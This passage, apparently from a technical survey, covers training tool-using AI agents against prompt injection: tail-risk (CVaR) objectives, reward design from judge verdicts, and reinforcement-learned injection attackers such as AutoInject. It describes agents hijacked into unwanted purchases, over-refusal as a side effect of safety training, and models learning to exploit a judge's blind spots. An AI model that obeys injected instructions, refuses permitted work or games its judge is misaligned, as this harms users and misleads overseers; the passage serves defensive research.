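As with the maximum, the developer can correct this by using fresh rollouts of the selected attacks. In the example, the new average is 10%, the correct value. Eight fresh tries for each of 100 selected attacks add 800 rollouts to the original 8,000 and estimate the average to within about two percentage points. The developer should also compute the gradient from the fresh rollouts, because the original rollouts of the selected attacks contain more hijacks than the agent normally produces.

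Re-testing is biased in the opposite direction. Suppose a tenth of the attacks succeed 50% of the time and the rest 5% of the time, so the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50%. If each attack is tried eight times, the tenth with the highest measured success rates appears to succeed 51% of the time. On fresh rollouts it succeeds only 44% of the time, because about one in eight of the selected attacks is a weak one that succeeded often enough by chance to displace a strong one. On average, the true CVaR lies between the two figures. The gap between them is wide when the attacks are similar in strength and narrow when a few stand out, so the developer can use it to judge whether there is a tail worth training on.

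### Easing into the tail

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a tool-calling agent was trained against prompt injections with a CVaR objective. The case for doing so relies on related work, mostly on text generation by language models.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, dealt with blindness to success by starting at α = 1 and lowering it. Their method, RA-RLHF, starts from a model already fine-tuned on good examples and trains on the whole batch for a set number of iterations, both so that the model first learns what a good output looks like. It then trains on a steadily smaller share of the batch, always the outputs with the lowest returns, until it reaches the target α. For example, with a batch of 100, a target of α = 0.2 and a schedule that shrinks the share from iteration 20 to iteration 180, the share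 falls by 0.005 per iteration. Training then uses the worst 60 outputs at iteration 100 and the worst 20 from iteration 180 on.

They tested the method on text completion, giving the model the start of a film review or online comment, often a hostile one, to continue in a positive or non-toxic way. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they compared RA-RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning on the prompts that started out worst. On film reviews, the average sentiment score for these prompts was −2.61 without any training, −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after RA-RLHF. The last two scores have standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 across three training runs, so the gap between them is uncertain. On the two toxicity tasks, scores rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83, with much less variation between runs. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on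 the reviews in a single run.

The gains came with a small loss of fluency. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2. Lowering the target α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

RA-RLHF selects its tail from batches with one completion per sampled prompt, so an output can land there because its prompt was hard or because the model happened to sample a bad completion for an easy one. Injection training should separate these cases, and ranking attacks by their success rates over several rollouts does so. The results on the hardest inputs are still encouraging, since those inputs roughly correspond to a tail over attacks. But nobody had optimized them against the model, as an attacker would.

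Liu and colleagues compare different values of α more cleanly, mainly on Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. They trained separate RA-RLHF models at five values and scored each on several tail fractions. The table shows scores on three tasks for the models trained at the smallest and largest values. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task and part of the outputs scored | Trained at α = 0.1 | Trained at α = 0.9 |
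|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Avoiding harmful answers, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxicity, worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Avoiding toxicity, worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on a small tail improved the worst outputs on all three tasks. It also slightly improved the broader average on harmful answers and toxicity, but seems to have worsened it on film reviews. The film review scores varied widely across the five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.25, so they are weak evidence of a trade-off. The first two rows suggest that training on something close to the mean can give much worse results in the tail than training on the tail would, with almost no sign of this in the average.

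Their own contribution is a single model that takes α as an input. During training, the method draws a value of α for each prompt, and a second small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for that prompt and α. The method then updates both networks using the gradients of the variational formula. A few extra parameters in the attention layers, about 1% of the total, adapt the model's behavior to the requested α. They trained the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the values in between. At α = 0.2 it scored 8.54 on harmful answers, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that value. When applied at one fixed α at a time, the learned threshold mostly beat RA-RLHF's hard selection of the lowest returns. Stating the desired α in the prompt worked less well than adding the parameters.

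The appeal for agents is that one set of weights could serve a payment tool at a small α and a shopping list at a larger one. But the objective would have to change first. It takes the tail within each prompt, so it would suffer from the vanishing gradient if the reward recorded only whether the agent was hijacked.

### Using the rollouts outside the tail

A schedule delays the waste of data, but the last stage of training still uses only the worst αN rollouts. A method by Luo and Delage addresses the waste directly, using the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles in the tail. For example, the 5% quantile of the return is the level that the return falls below in 5% of rollouts, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average of the quantiles from 0% to 10%. Luo and Delage write the objective as a weighted sum of CVaR and the average of the tail quantiles. The two terms are mathematically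 equal, so the objective keeps the same value, but the gradient that training can estimate from a batch changes.

Quantiles have an advantage here because the best achievable quantile from one state follows from those of the states that come after it. A second network, the critic, can therefore learn to predict quantiles from every step of every rollout, good or bad. For the 10% quantile, the critic's penalty for predicting one point too high is nine times its penalty for predicting one point too low, so the prediction settles where a tenth of the outcomes lie below it. In the simplest version, an action that leads to a worse result than predicted receives a score of −0.9 and any other action receives +0.1, so successful rollouts also contribute a small training signal. In tests on simpler decision problems where the cautious behavior was known in advance, the combined method substantially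 improved on the CVaR gradient alone.

Using this method for a language model agent would require a critic that can read a long context and predict a range of quantiles, and GRPO is popular partly because it has no critic. The theory also assumes that returns vary continuously, but yes-or-no verdicts produce discrete returns.

Luo and Delage review several less demanding remedies from earlier work. Return capping counts a rollout that beats the threshold as if it had only just reached it. The objective stays the same, but training can assign the capped return to individual steps and so learn from all the rollouts. Another approach mixes a cautious policy with an ordinary one. This works well if the two choose the same actions in most situations, which seems true of an agent that mostly reads harmless pages. A third approach samples dangerous conditions more often than they naturally occur.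 Luo and Delage consider it a drawback that this requires control over the environment's randomness, but in injection training the developer has that control, because they decide which page contains which comment. Giving the strongest attacks more rollouts is therefore the easiest of these remedies to adopt, provided the developer still tests weaker attacks often enough to notice when one becomes dangerous.

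### Finding failures that have become rare

Choosing strong attacks does not help much once the agent resists nearly all of them. If the strongest remaining injection succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, eight rollouts will contain a hijack less than 1% of the time, so the agent will usually have no hijack to learn from.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a second model that learns to produce the first model's bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, defines a target distribution

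$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\gamma r(x,y)},$$

which favors outputs $y$ that have a low reward $r$ but that the model might still plausibly write. With γ = 1, an output whose reward is 5 points lower than another's gains a factor of about 148 over it. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the second model, called the proposal, learns to approximate it. At each step the proposal generates a set of outputs, and the method weights them by how probable they are under the target relative to the proposal. Training then lowers the first model's probability of producing them, in addition to an ordinary reinforcement learning update that maintains the average reward. As the first model improves, the target moves with it, and the proposal has to keep up.

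In a toy experiment, DistilGPT2 added at most two tokens to a short prompt, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the probability of offensive output exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

They also trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe draws two sets of samples per step, so it made half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return and the share of very bad outputs, at least where that share was low. A version that reweighted the model's own samples instead of using a separate proposal did worse.

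They then attacked the models with GCG, which uses a model's gradients to search for tokens that make the model misbehave when added to the prompt. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 outputs scored below the reward threshold. RePULSe seemed to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts per model.

RePULSe searches for bad outputs to a given input, which complements an attacker's search for inputs that lead to bad outputs. In injection training, the proposal model would be a copy of the agent that obeys injections more readily, and it would supply examples of hijacks that the agent itself has almost stopped producing. The correction for sampling from the copy stays simple because tools respond in the same way to both models, so the probabilities of their responses cancel.

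The method has limits that matter for agents. Zhao and colleagues found that it helped when the main model was close to the end of its training, but in settings with a weaker KL penalty, where longer training still brought large gains, it fell far behind baselines trained for twice as many passes over the data. They also expect the proposal to have little to learn from at the start when the main model is already well trained. The proposal is itself a model trained to misbehave, so its developer has to keep it from leaking.

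### Gradual weights instead of a cutoff

When CVaR averages over the 100 worst attacks, it gives the hundredth full weight and the next one none. WARDEN, a method introduced in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), varies the weights gradually with the loss. Like CVaR, it trains against the reweighting of the examples that gives the highest loss, but it limits the KL divergence from equal weights instead of capping each weight at 1/α times its normal share. The resulting weights are proportional to $e^{L_i/T}$, where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly training concentrates on the hardest examples.

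For agent A's ten comments, with success rates as losses, a temperature of 0.1 would put 83% of the weight on the strongest comment and 11% on the next. A temperature of 1 would give them 15% and 12%, close to the 10% that each gets in ordinary training. Every comment keeps some weight at any temperature, so training uses all the data.

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on jailbreaks. They added it to three existing adversarial training methods that attack a model by altering the numerical vectors representing the prompt's words. Gradients are available for this kind of attack. They tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 40 harmful requests, made plainly or with human-written or automated jailbreaks.

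WARDEN reduced the ASR most where the original method's ASR was highest. On Mistral-7B, it cut the average ASR of a method called CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the average score on the usefulness tests stayed at about 74%. On Zephyr-7B, it cut CAPO's ASR from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the score on 40 simple harmless queries fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. This drop makes the Zephyr model unfit for most purposes, but the paper's discussion of its results does not mention it. On Llama-3-8B, one variant eliminated successful attacks but reduced the harmless-query score from 100% to 65%. Another combination on the same model lowered the ASR from 3.1% to 1.25% and raised the harmless-query score from 90% to 100%.

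As Zhang and colleagues let the weights move further from equality, the ASR fell at first and then rose again, which they attribute to training too much on a few hard examples. How the temperature was set mattered even more. Recomputing it at every step led to the 20.6% on Mistral-7B. Learning it gradually gave 36.9%, and holding its main component fixed gave 53.6%, which is worse than the 44.1% of the original method without reweighting. With 40 requests, some of these differences may be noise, but they give reason to doubt that extra weight on hard cases always helps.

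For injection training, the harmless-query results may matter more, because an agent can minimize a loss that counts only hijacks, including one on a tail of attacks, by refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues apply the reweighting only to the adversarial loss and leave any separate usefulness loss unchanged. CAPO has no separate usefulness loss, which may explain why it was the method that did worse on Zephyr. An agent's developer should similarly protect usefulness by keeping ordinary tasks in every batch, outside the tail selection.

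### Controlling tail risk while the agent runs

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the one directly relevant experiment on tail risk in tool-using agents. The system it presents, TAS, involves no training and instead checks each step as the agent works. When the agent proposes an action, TAS samples several possible outcomes and gives each a risk score, using fixed rules and a language model. It then averages the highest scores, with the most weight on the very worst, and compares the result with a risk budget for the whole task. Steps already taken use up part of this budget. If the proposed step would exceed what is left, TAS rejects it and asks for another. After a few failed attempts, it ends the task with a safe default response.

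On the benchmark Agent Security Bench, TAS lowered the average ASR of indirect injections from 48.6% to 29.7% across four models, and the agents completed slightly more tasks when there was no attack. On AgentDojo, it lowered the ASR of an agent built on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%. For GPT-5.2, the ASR fell from 6.8% to 1.4%, and utility hardly changed.

Pan and colleagues also replaced the tail measure with a plain average and kept the rest of the system the same. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of indirect injections on Agent Security Bench.

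| Model | No defence | TAS with a plain average | TAS with the tail measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 45.5% | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 23.8% | 23.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 72.5% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 68.8% | 42.3% |

The tail measure did better than the plain average with every model, by 6 to 27 percentage points. This is the best available sign that focusing on the tail helps agents resist injection attacks. The size of the benefit is less certain, because with the plain average, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were hijacked more often than with no defence. That is odd for a system that can only reject risky steps and ask for others, so something besides the choice of measure may have contributed to the gap.

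The tail in TAS also differs from the one that training would use. It consists of the worst possible outcomes of a single action, scored by estimated harm, whereas the training tail would consist of the attacks that succeed most often. The experiment therefore supports considering the worst cases when judging an agent's next step, but it doesn't show whether an agent trained on the worst attacks would resist new ones.

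## Turning safety verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every episode, but an episode produces only a transcript and a changed environment, such as an edited shopping list. A program or a judge model has to decide from these whether the injection worked and whether the agent finished its task, and the developer then has to assign rewards to those verdicts. If a verdict is wrong, training rewards the wrong behavior, and even if it is correct, a badly chosen reward may not change the agent at all.

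### Programs and judge models

A program can reach a verdict by checking the final state of the environment. AgentDojo does this with handwritten checks. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the checks, as well as the environments, user tasks and injected tasks. For each task, a model lists the conditions that the final state should meet and writes a small function to test each one. The score is the share of conditions met. Any valid route to the right result counts, because the checks cover only the final state.

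But some hijacks don't show in the final state. An agent that adds the turnips and later removes them would pass, and so would one that leaks the user's address in a web search, if the environment keeps no record of searches. The developer can have the program check the tool calls too, but then has to decide in advance which calls count as a hijack. Programs can also misjudge sensible behavior. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) found in *Learning to Inject* that models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which broke AgentDojo's pipeline because it requires the agent to act at once.

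Checks written by a model may also contain plain mistakes. Three master's students reviewed the 92 candidate test tasks in ToolHazard, comparing the checks with their own judgement on one episode per task. The checks matched the students' judgement in over 95% of cases, and the researchers kept 87 tasks after removing faulty or ambiguous ones. The training set's checks came from the same process, but Mou and colleagues report no human comparison for them.

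A judge model reads the episode and labels it. It can handle attack goals that no simple check covers, such as getting the agent to praise turnips in its final answer. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such judges are wrong. Its method, CoDeL, trains an agent against injections that change as the agent improves, and it uses several judges. One decides whether an attack succeeded over a whole episode, and two others grade single steps, one for safety and one for progress on the user's task. Three human experts labeled 80 examples per judge from each of three benchmarks, and the judges' accuracy was between 90% and 95%. Across the three benchmarks, the safety judge missed 9 of the 102 steps that obeyed an injection and mislabeled 6 of the 108 that resisted one. The whole-episode judge missed 9 of 120 successful attacks and reported success for 9 of 120 failed ones.

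These error rates matter more as the agent improves. Suppose a judge catches 91% of hijacks but also flags 3% of clean episodes. If the agent is hijacked in 1% of episodes, about three quarters of the flagged episodes will be clean, and training would mostly punish the agent for behaving correctly.

### Sixteen rollouts

The simplest reward is 1 if the agent resists the injection and 0 if it obeys. If a share $h$ of the rollouts in a GRPO group are hijacks, the advantages are

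$$A_{\text{hijacked}}=-\sqrt{\frac{1-h}{h}},\qquad A_{\text{resisted}}=+\sqrt{\frac{h}{1-h}}.$$

With one hijack in 16 rollouts, the mean reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The hijacked rollout gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. The last column of the table shows the advantages when the developer tries to focus on the tail by keeping only the four worst rollouts and computing the advantages from those.

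| Hijacks in 16 rollouts | Advantages of a hijack and of a resisted attack, all 16 kept | The same, worst 4 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no signal | no signal |
| 1 | −3.87 and +0.26 | −1.73 and +0.58 |
| 6 | −1.29 and +0.77 | no signal |
| 15 | −0.26 and +3.87 | no signal |
| 16 | no signal | no signal |

If six of a group's 16 rollouts are hijacked, the worst four are all hijacks, so the group gives no signal. This is the vanishing gradient of CVaR with yes-or-no costs, occurring within a single group. Truncation leaves a signal only when the group contains one, two or three hijacks. If an injection works 40% of the time, 94% of groups fall outside that range, so the agent learns almost nothing from an attack it badly needs to resist.

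The developer could compute the advantages from all 16 rollouts, then drop the 12 best. Each of the four remaining hijacks would keep its advantage of −1.29. But the update would contain no examples of resisting the attack and would leave out two hijacks just as bad as the four it kept. With yes-or-no verdicts, it is better to keep the whole group and apply the tail selection to attacks.

Once hijacks are rare, most groups contain none, even if the developer keeps all 16 rollouts. False verdicts are most harmful at this stage, because GRPO penalizes a rollout most when it is the only one in its group judged to be hijacked, even if the verdict is wrong. A judge that wrongly reports a hijack in 3% of clean episodes will do so at least once in 39% of groups in which the agent resisted every time. If a group has one such false report, the misjudged rollout gets an advantage of −3.87. Having a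 second judge or a person check lone reported hijacks before each update would take little work, since there are few of them.

With only two possible rewards, a harsher penalty has no effect on standard GRPO, because the size of the penalty doesn't appear in the formula. If the developer changes the reward for a hijack from 0 to −100, the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the gap between the two rewards, so the advantages stay the same.

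### Task success minus hijack

An agent that never opens the recipe page would earn a perfect score under a reward for resistance alone. Mou and colleagues avoid this in ToolHazard-Align, their training set, with the reward

$$R(\tau)=R_{\text{task}}(\tau)-R_{\text{injected}}(\tau),$$

where both terms come from programs that check the final state. If each term is either 0 or 1, an agent that writes the correct shopping list and ignores the comment gets 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0. An agent that only adds the turnips gets −1.

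An agent that writes the correct list but also adds the turnips gets 0, the same as one that does nothing. That may be acceptable for turnips, but not when an agent pays the user's rent and then sends the rest of the money to a stranger. A developer can multiply $R_{\text{injected}}$ by a weight $\lambda$ to match the penalty to the harm. If the agent completes the task with probability $t$ and obeys the injection with probability $h$, its average reward is $t-\lambda h$ for acting and 0 for doing nothing. With $t=0.7$ and $h=0.3$, the average reward for acting is 0.4 when $\lambda=1$ and −0.2 when $\lambda=3$. A heavy penalty therefore makes doing nothing the best policy for an agent that hasn't yet learned to resist injections, so the developer may want to raise $\lambda$ gradually.

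To build the training data, Mou and colleagues generated 60 environments, such as a hotel booking system and a pharmacy's records, with five tasks in each. They combined the 300 tasks with six ways of wording an injection to make 1,800 candidates. After removing invalid cases and injections the agent would never encounter, they had 1,040. They used 711 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates successful episodes from clean environments, and the other 329 for GRPO in environments with injections. GRPO ran for at most 50 steps, each using 64 tasks with eight rollouts per task.

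The table compares the original models with two trained versions. "Clean training" means fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without the adversarial environments. ToolHazard-Bench is the paper's own test set, which doesn't overlap with the training environments. Utility was measured with injections present.

| Model and training | ToolHazard-Bench: utility | ToolHazard-Bench: ASR | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDojo: ASR |
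|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 38.2% | 25.1% | 30.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, clean training | 68.9% | 32.4% | 40.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, ToolHazard-Align | 70.7% | 22.8% | 41.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 67.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 73.9% | 19.3% | 46.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ToolHazard-Align | 75.9% | 18.1% | 52.1% | 18.3% |

Clean training made the smaller model much better at its tasks but also easier to hijack on ToolHazard-Bench, probably because it became capable enough to carry out the attacker's tasks. Adding the injections and the second reward term removed this extra vulnerability. On the larger model, clean training produced nearly all of the drop in ASR on ToolHazard-Bench, and ToolHazard-Align lowered it by only one more point. The effect was clearer on AgentDojo, where the ASR fell by 6 points for the smaller model and 9 for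 the larger.

They also trained the larger model on three of the six wordings and tested it on the other three. The ASR was 37.2% for the original model, 28.8% after clean training and 26.9% after training on the three wordings. Training on all six gave 25.5%. So the subtraction reward preserved utility, but most of what the model learned about injections seems to have been specific to the environments or wordings it was trained on. Attacks using fixed templates still succeeded about a quarter of the time, so the agent is far from withstanding the worst case.

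### Held, baited or unclear

CoDeL's safety judge labels each step "held" if the step ignored or declined the injection, "baited" if it did what the injection asked, and "unclear" if the judge could not tell. A separate judge labels whether the same step advanced the user's task, made no difference or wasted the turn. Both judges are Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model.

| Safety label | Reward | Progress label | Reward |
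|---|---|---|---|
| Held | +2.00 | Advance | +1.20 |
| Unclear | −0.50 | Neutral | −0.15 |
| Baited | −8.00 | Waste | −2.50 |

The reward is the sum of the two, minus up to 0.50 if the agent's output is in the wrong format. CoDeL grades one step at a time, starting just after the agent reads the injection, so the agent isn't penalized for the harmless step of opening the page. The drawback is that the judge has to infer the purpose of a single step from the history before it.

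Yang and colleagues set the baited penalty by asking how likely an attack should be before the agent declines to act. If the agent acts, it gets 3.20 when the content is benign and −10.50 when it is an attack. If it declines and stops, it gets −0.50 either way. The two options are equally good when the probability of an attack is

$$p^*=\frac{3.20+0.50}{3.20+10.50}\approx 27\%.$$

A penalty of −5 would raise this threshold to about 35%, and a penalty of −12 would lower it to 21%, where an agent is expected to start refusing too much. The "waste" penalty is meant to stop an agent from collecting the full safety reward by repeating a harmless tool call forever. The value for "unclear" is also the fallback if the judge stops working, since giving every response in a group the same reward removes the safety signal without biasing it.

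CoDeL uses a variant of GRPO called GDPO, which standardizes each reward term within the group before adding the terms. Its update therefore doesn't follow this calculation, though the calculation is still a good way to think about penalties. If a group of eight responses contains seven held and one baited, the baited one gets a safety advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is −5, −8 or −12. A single "unclear" among seven held also gets −2.65. The spacing of the three safety rewards matters only when all three labels occur in the same group. With six held, one unclear and one baited, the advantages are +0.47, −0.28 and −2.56.

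Standardizing the terms separately helps protect usefulness. Suppose that one of eight responses obeys the injection, one refuses and stops, and six continue the user's task safely. If GRPO standardizes the summed rewards, the hijack gets −2.55, the refusal −0.34 and the others +0.48. The large penalty for obeying the injection inflates the standard deviation, so the needless refusal is barely penalized. GDPO, which standardizes each term separately, gives −4.38, −1.35 and +0.96 before a final rescaling. This raises the refusal's penalty from 13% of the hijack's to 31%.

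On AgentDojo, CoDeL lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 36.4% to 4.2% and raised benign utility from 63.2% to 77.9%. Versions with parts of the reward removed or changed did worse.

| Version of CoDeL | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| GRPO instead of GDPO | 11.0% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| No progress reward | 11.9% | 57.4% | 49.2% |
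| No safety reward | 23.7% | 64.7% | 40.7% |

Dropping the progress reward lowered utility, as expected, but also nearly tripled the ASR. One possible reason is that the progress judge labels a step that carries out an injected instruction as "waste", and so catches some of the safety judge's errors. The method also multiplies the advantage by up to 2.5 for steps from successful attacks in which the agent strayed from its task only after several turns. This gives extra weight to attacks that are hard to notice, much as CVaR does for attacks that often succeed. Without this multiplier, the ASR was 7.6%. If the whole-episode judge also scored these tests, its false alarms could account for several points of any of these ASRs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

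### Grading the harm

CoDeL's labels separate clear cases from unclear ones, but every hijack counts the same. A developer could grade hijacks by harm instead. In the shopping example, the loss might be 0 if the agent ignores the comment, 1 if it opens a link that the comment recommends, 2 if it adds turnips to the list, and 3 if it orders and pays for them. Suppose these outcomes have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The mean loss is

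$$0.05\times1+0.03\times2+0.02\times3=0.17.$$

At α = 0.04, the tail is the worst 4% of episodes. Half of them are payments and half are additions to the list, so CVaR is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. With yes-or-no verdicts, CVaR would be at its ceiling of 1 and training would have no gradient. With grades, there is a gradient because turning payments into lesser failures lowers CVaR. But once all the payments have become additions to the list, every episode in the tail has a loss of 2 and the gradient vanishes again. Grades therefore make ties less common but don't rule them out.

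Which agent looks safer can depend on the numbers assigned to the grades. Suppose a second agent has probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0 and 0.03 for the same outcomes. It pays for turnips more often but never adds them to the list without paying. The table gives the CVaR of both agents at α = 0.04.

| Losses for the four outcomes | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
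| 0, 1, 2, 10 | 6.00 | 7.75 |
| 0, 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.75 | 2.50 |

The two agents tie on the evenly spaced scale. The first is safer if a payment counts as 10, and the second is safer if an unwanted item on the list is nearly as bad as a payment. All three scales rank the outcomes in the same order, so choosing between them requires the developer to make a value judgment about how many spoiled shopping lists are as bad as one unauthorized payment. When the harms have a price, the developer can use that. Otherwise, the developer should at least write the scale down before training, because it is easy to adjust the scale afterwards until the preferred agent is rated safer.

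Group standardization can also undo the grading of harm. If one rollout in a group of 16 opens the attacker's link and the rest have a loss of 0, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.87. If the one rollout makes a payment instead, it gets the same advantage, even though its loss is three times as large. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.94 and −2.81, which preserves the ratio of 1 to 3. A developer who grades harm should therefore drop the division, and can compensate for the weaker signal from rare hijacks by giving them larger losses.

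### A judge's probability as the reward

A judge can also output an estimated probability of a violation, which training can use directly. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability for a fixed question. The experiments cover single-turn chat, where a user makes a harmful request and the model should decline. They involve no tools or injections, but they compare reward designs more directly than any of the agent studies.

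They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, using eight responses per prompt. On harmful prompts the reward was $1-p_{\text{harm}}$, where $p_{\text{harm}}$ is Jev's probability that the response is harmful. A binarized version, run only on Llama, gave 1 if $p_{\text{harm}}$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The table gives two values for each trained model, one for each of two training runs with different random seeds. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that sound harmful. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which another model rated the trained model's answer above the original's.

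| Model and reward | Attack success on HarmBench | Win rate against the original | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Llama, binarized | 16.3%, 16.7% | 27.5%, 33.9% | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% | 42.8%, 22.9% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 50% | 17.9% |
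| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 16.8%, 19.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 44.1%, 46.5% | 70.2%, 26.6% |

On Llama, the probability reward did much better than the binarized one with one seed and about the same with the other. Results also changed a lot during training. In the second probability run, attack success rose from 1.3% at step 200 to 15.3% at step 300. The HarmBench results alone are therefore moderate evidence for the probability reward. On Qwen, the closest comparison is a run with yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. Its attack success ended at 17.0% and 19.7%, well above that of the probability reward, but the run changed the judge as well as the form of the reward.

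A stronger argument for using the probability is that it gives the model more to learn from, because fewer groups of responses receive identical rewards. For harmful prompts on Llama, all eight responses had the same reward in 92% of groups with the binarized reward and in 70% to 75% with the probability. On Qwen, the share was 40% with the probability, compared with about 85% with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

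Some of the extra signal isn't useful. In the first 50 steps on Llama, rewards within groups that carried a signal had a standard deviation of only 0.06 when the reward used the probability, compared with 0.41 when it was binarized. Dividing by the standard deviation scales both to the same spread. If 15 responses have a $p_{\text{harm}}$ of 0.01 and one has 0.03, the last gets an advantage of −3.87, although all 16 are probably harmless. CVaR would have the same problem. The tail would keep its gradient because probabilities rarely tie, but if it were full of hijacks rated 0.97 to 0.99, they would be ranked by how obvious they were to the judge rather than by how much harm they did.

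Training on the probability made the models less helpful. All 15 of the Llama checkpoints that Lee and colleagues tested lost to the original on ordinary instructions. To fix this, they added a term for prompts that were benign or close to the borderline. For these, Jev rated the response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the reward became

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4}-p_{\text{refusal}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is the expected rating. This raised the win rate above 50% on Llama and most of the way back on Qwen, and attack success stayed low in three of the four runs. It did not solve over-refusal. One Qwen run still refused 70% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 18% for the original. For an agent, the counterpart would be a progress reward on clean episodes, as in CoDeL, together with a separate test on pages that contain legitimate instructions.

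### An attacker that nearly always fails

A developer who trains an attacker with reinforcement learning has the same problem in reverse. The attacker gets plenty of successes to learn from against a weak agent, but nearly every injection fails against a strong one, and the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every reward is 0. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no successes. An injection also succeeds only if the agent makes a specific tool call with the right arguments, so an attempt that nearly works gets the same reward as one that comes nowhere close.

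Chen and colleagues address this in AutoInject, which trains a small model to write injections, by adding a comparison. AutoInject keeps the best injection found so far. A separate feedback model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each new attempt next to that one, reasons about which is more likely to work, and then picks one. The probability it assigns to the new attempt becomes part of the reward:

$$R=a\,r_{\text{success}}+b\,r_{\text{task}}+c\,r_{\text{comparison}}.$$

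Two failed injections now get different scores, so the attacker can improve before its first success. The weight $c$ changes during training so that the comparison guides the early stages without outweighing real successes later. The middle term rewards the attacker when the agent also completes the user's task, because an attack that leaves the task unfinished is easier to notice. This term applies only if the attacker can observe whether the agent completed the task.

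The comparison mattered more against the harder target, GPT-5-nano. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing it lowered the attack success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, and from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano. A developer who rewarded the attacker only for success would have underestimated GPT-5-nano's weakness by about a third. An attacker with a success-only reward also tends to end up using only a few tricks.

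*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes another dense score, in which a judge rates the agent's first response from 1 to 10 by how willing it seems to pursue the attacker's goal. Both scores only estimate whether an attack succeeds. The comparison measures what the feedback model rates as persuasive, and the rating measures apparent intent, so it can be high even if the agent would have stopped before acting. Both scores are useful for guiding the search, but the developer should use the program's verdict to decide which attacks count as successes and which to train the defender on.

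The attacker's reward doesn't have to be the negative of the defender's. *GPT-Red*, by Wallace and colleagues, uses asymmetric rewards, for example. AutoInject gives its highest reward when the agent finishes the user's task and also obeys the injection, while ToolHazard-Align gives the defender the same reward for that outcome as for doing nothing.

### How the players exploit a judge

Training reinforces whatever behavior the judge rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake. Before training, Lee and colleagues checked their judge, Jev, against human labels. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A model trained against such a judge could learn to produce harmful responses that the judge passes.

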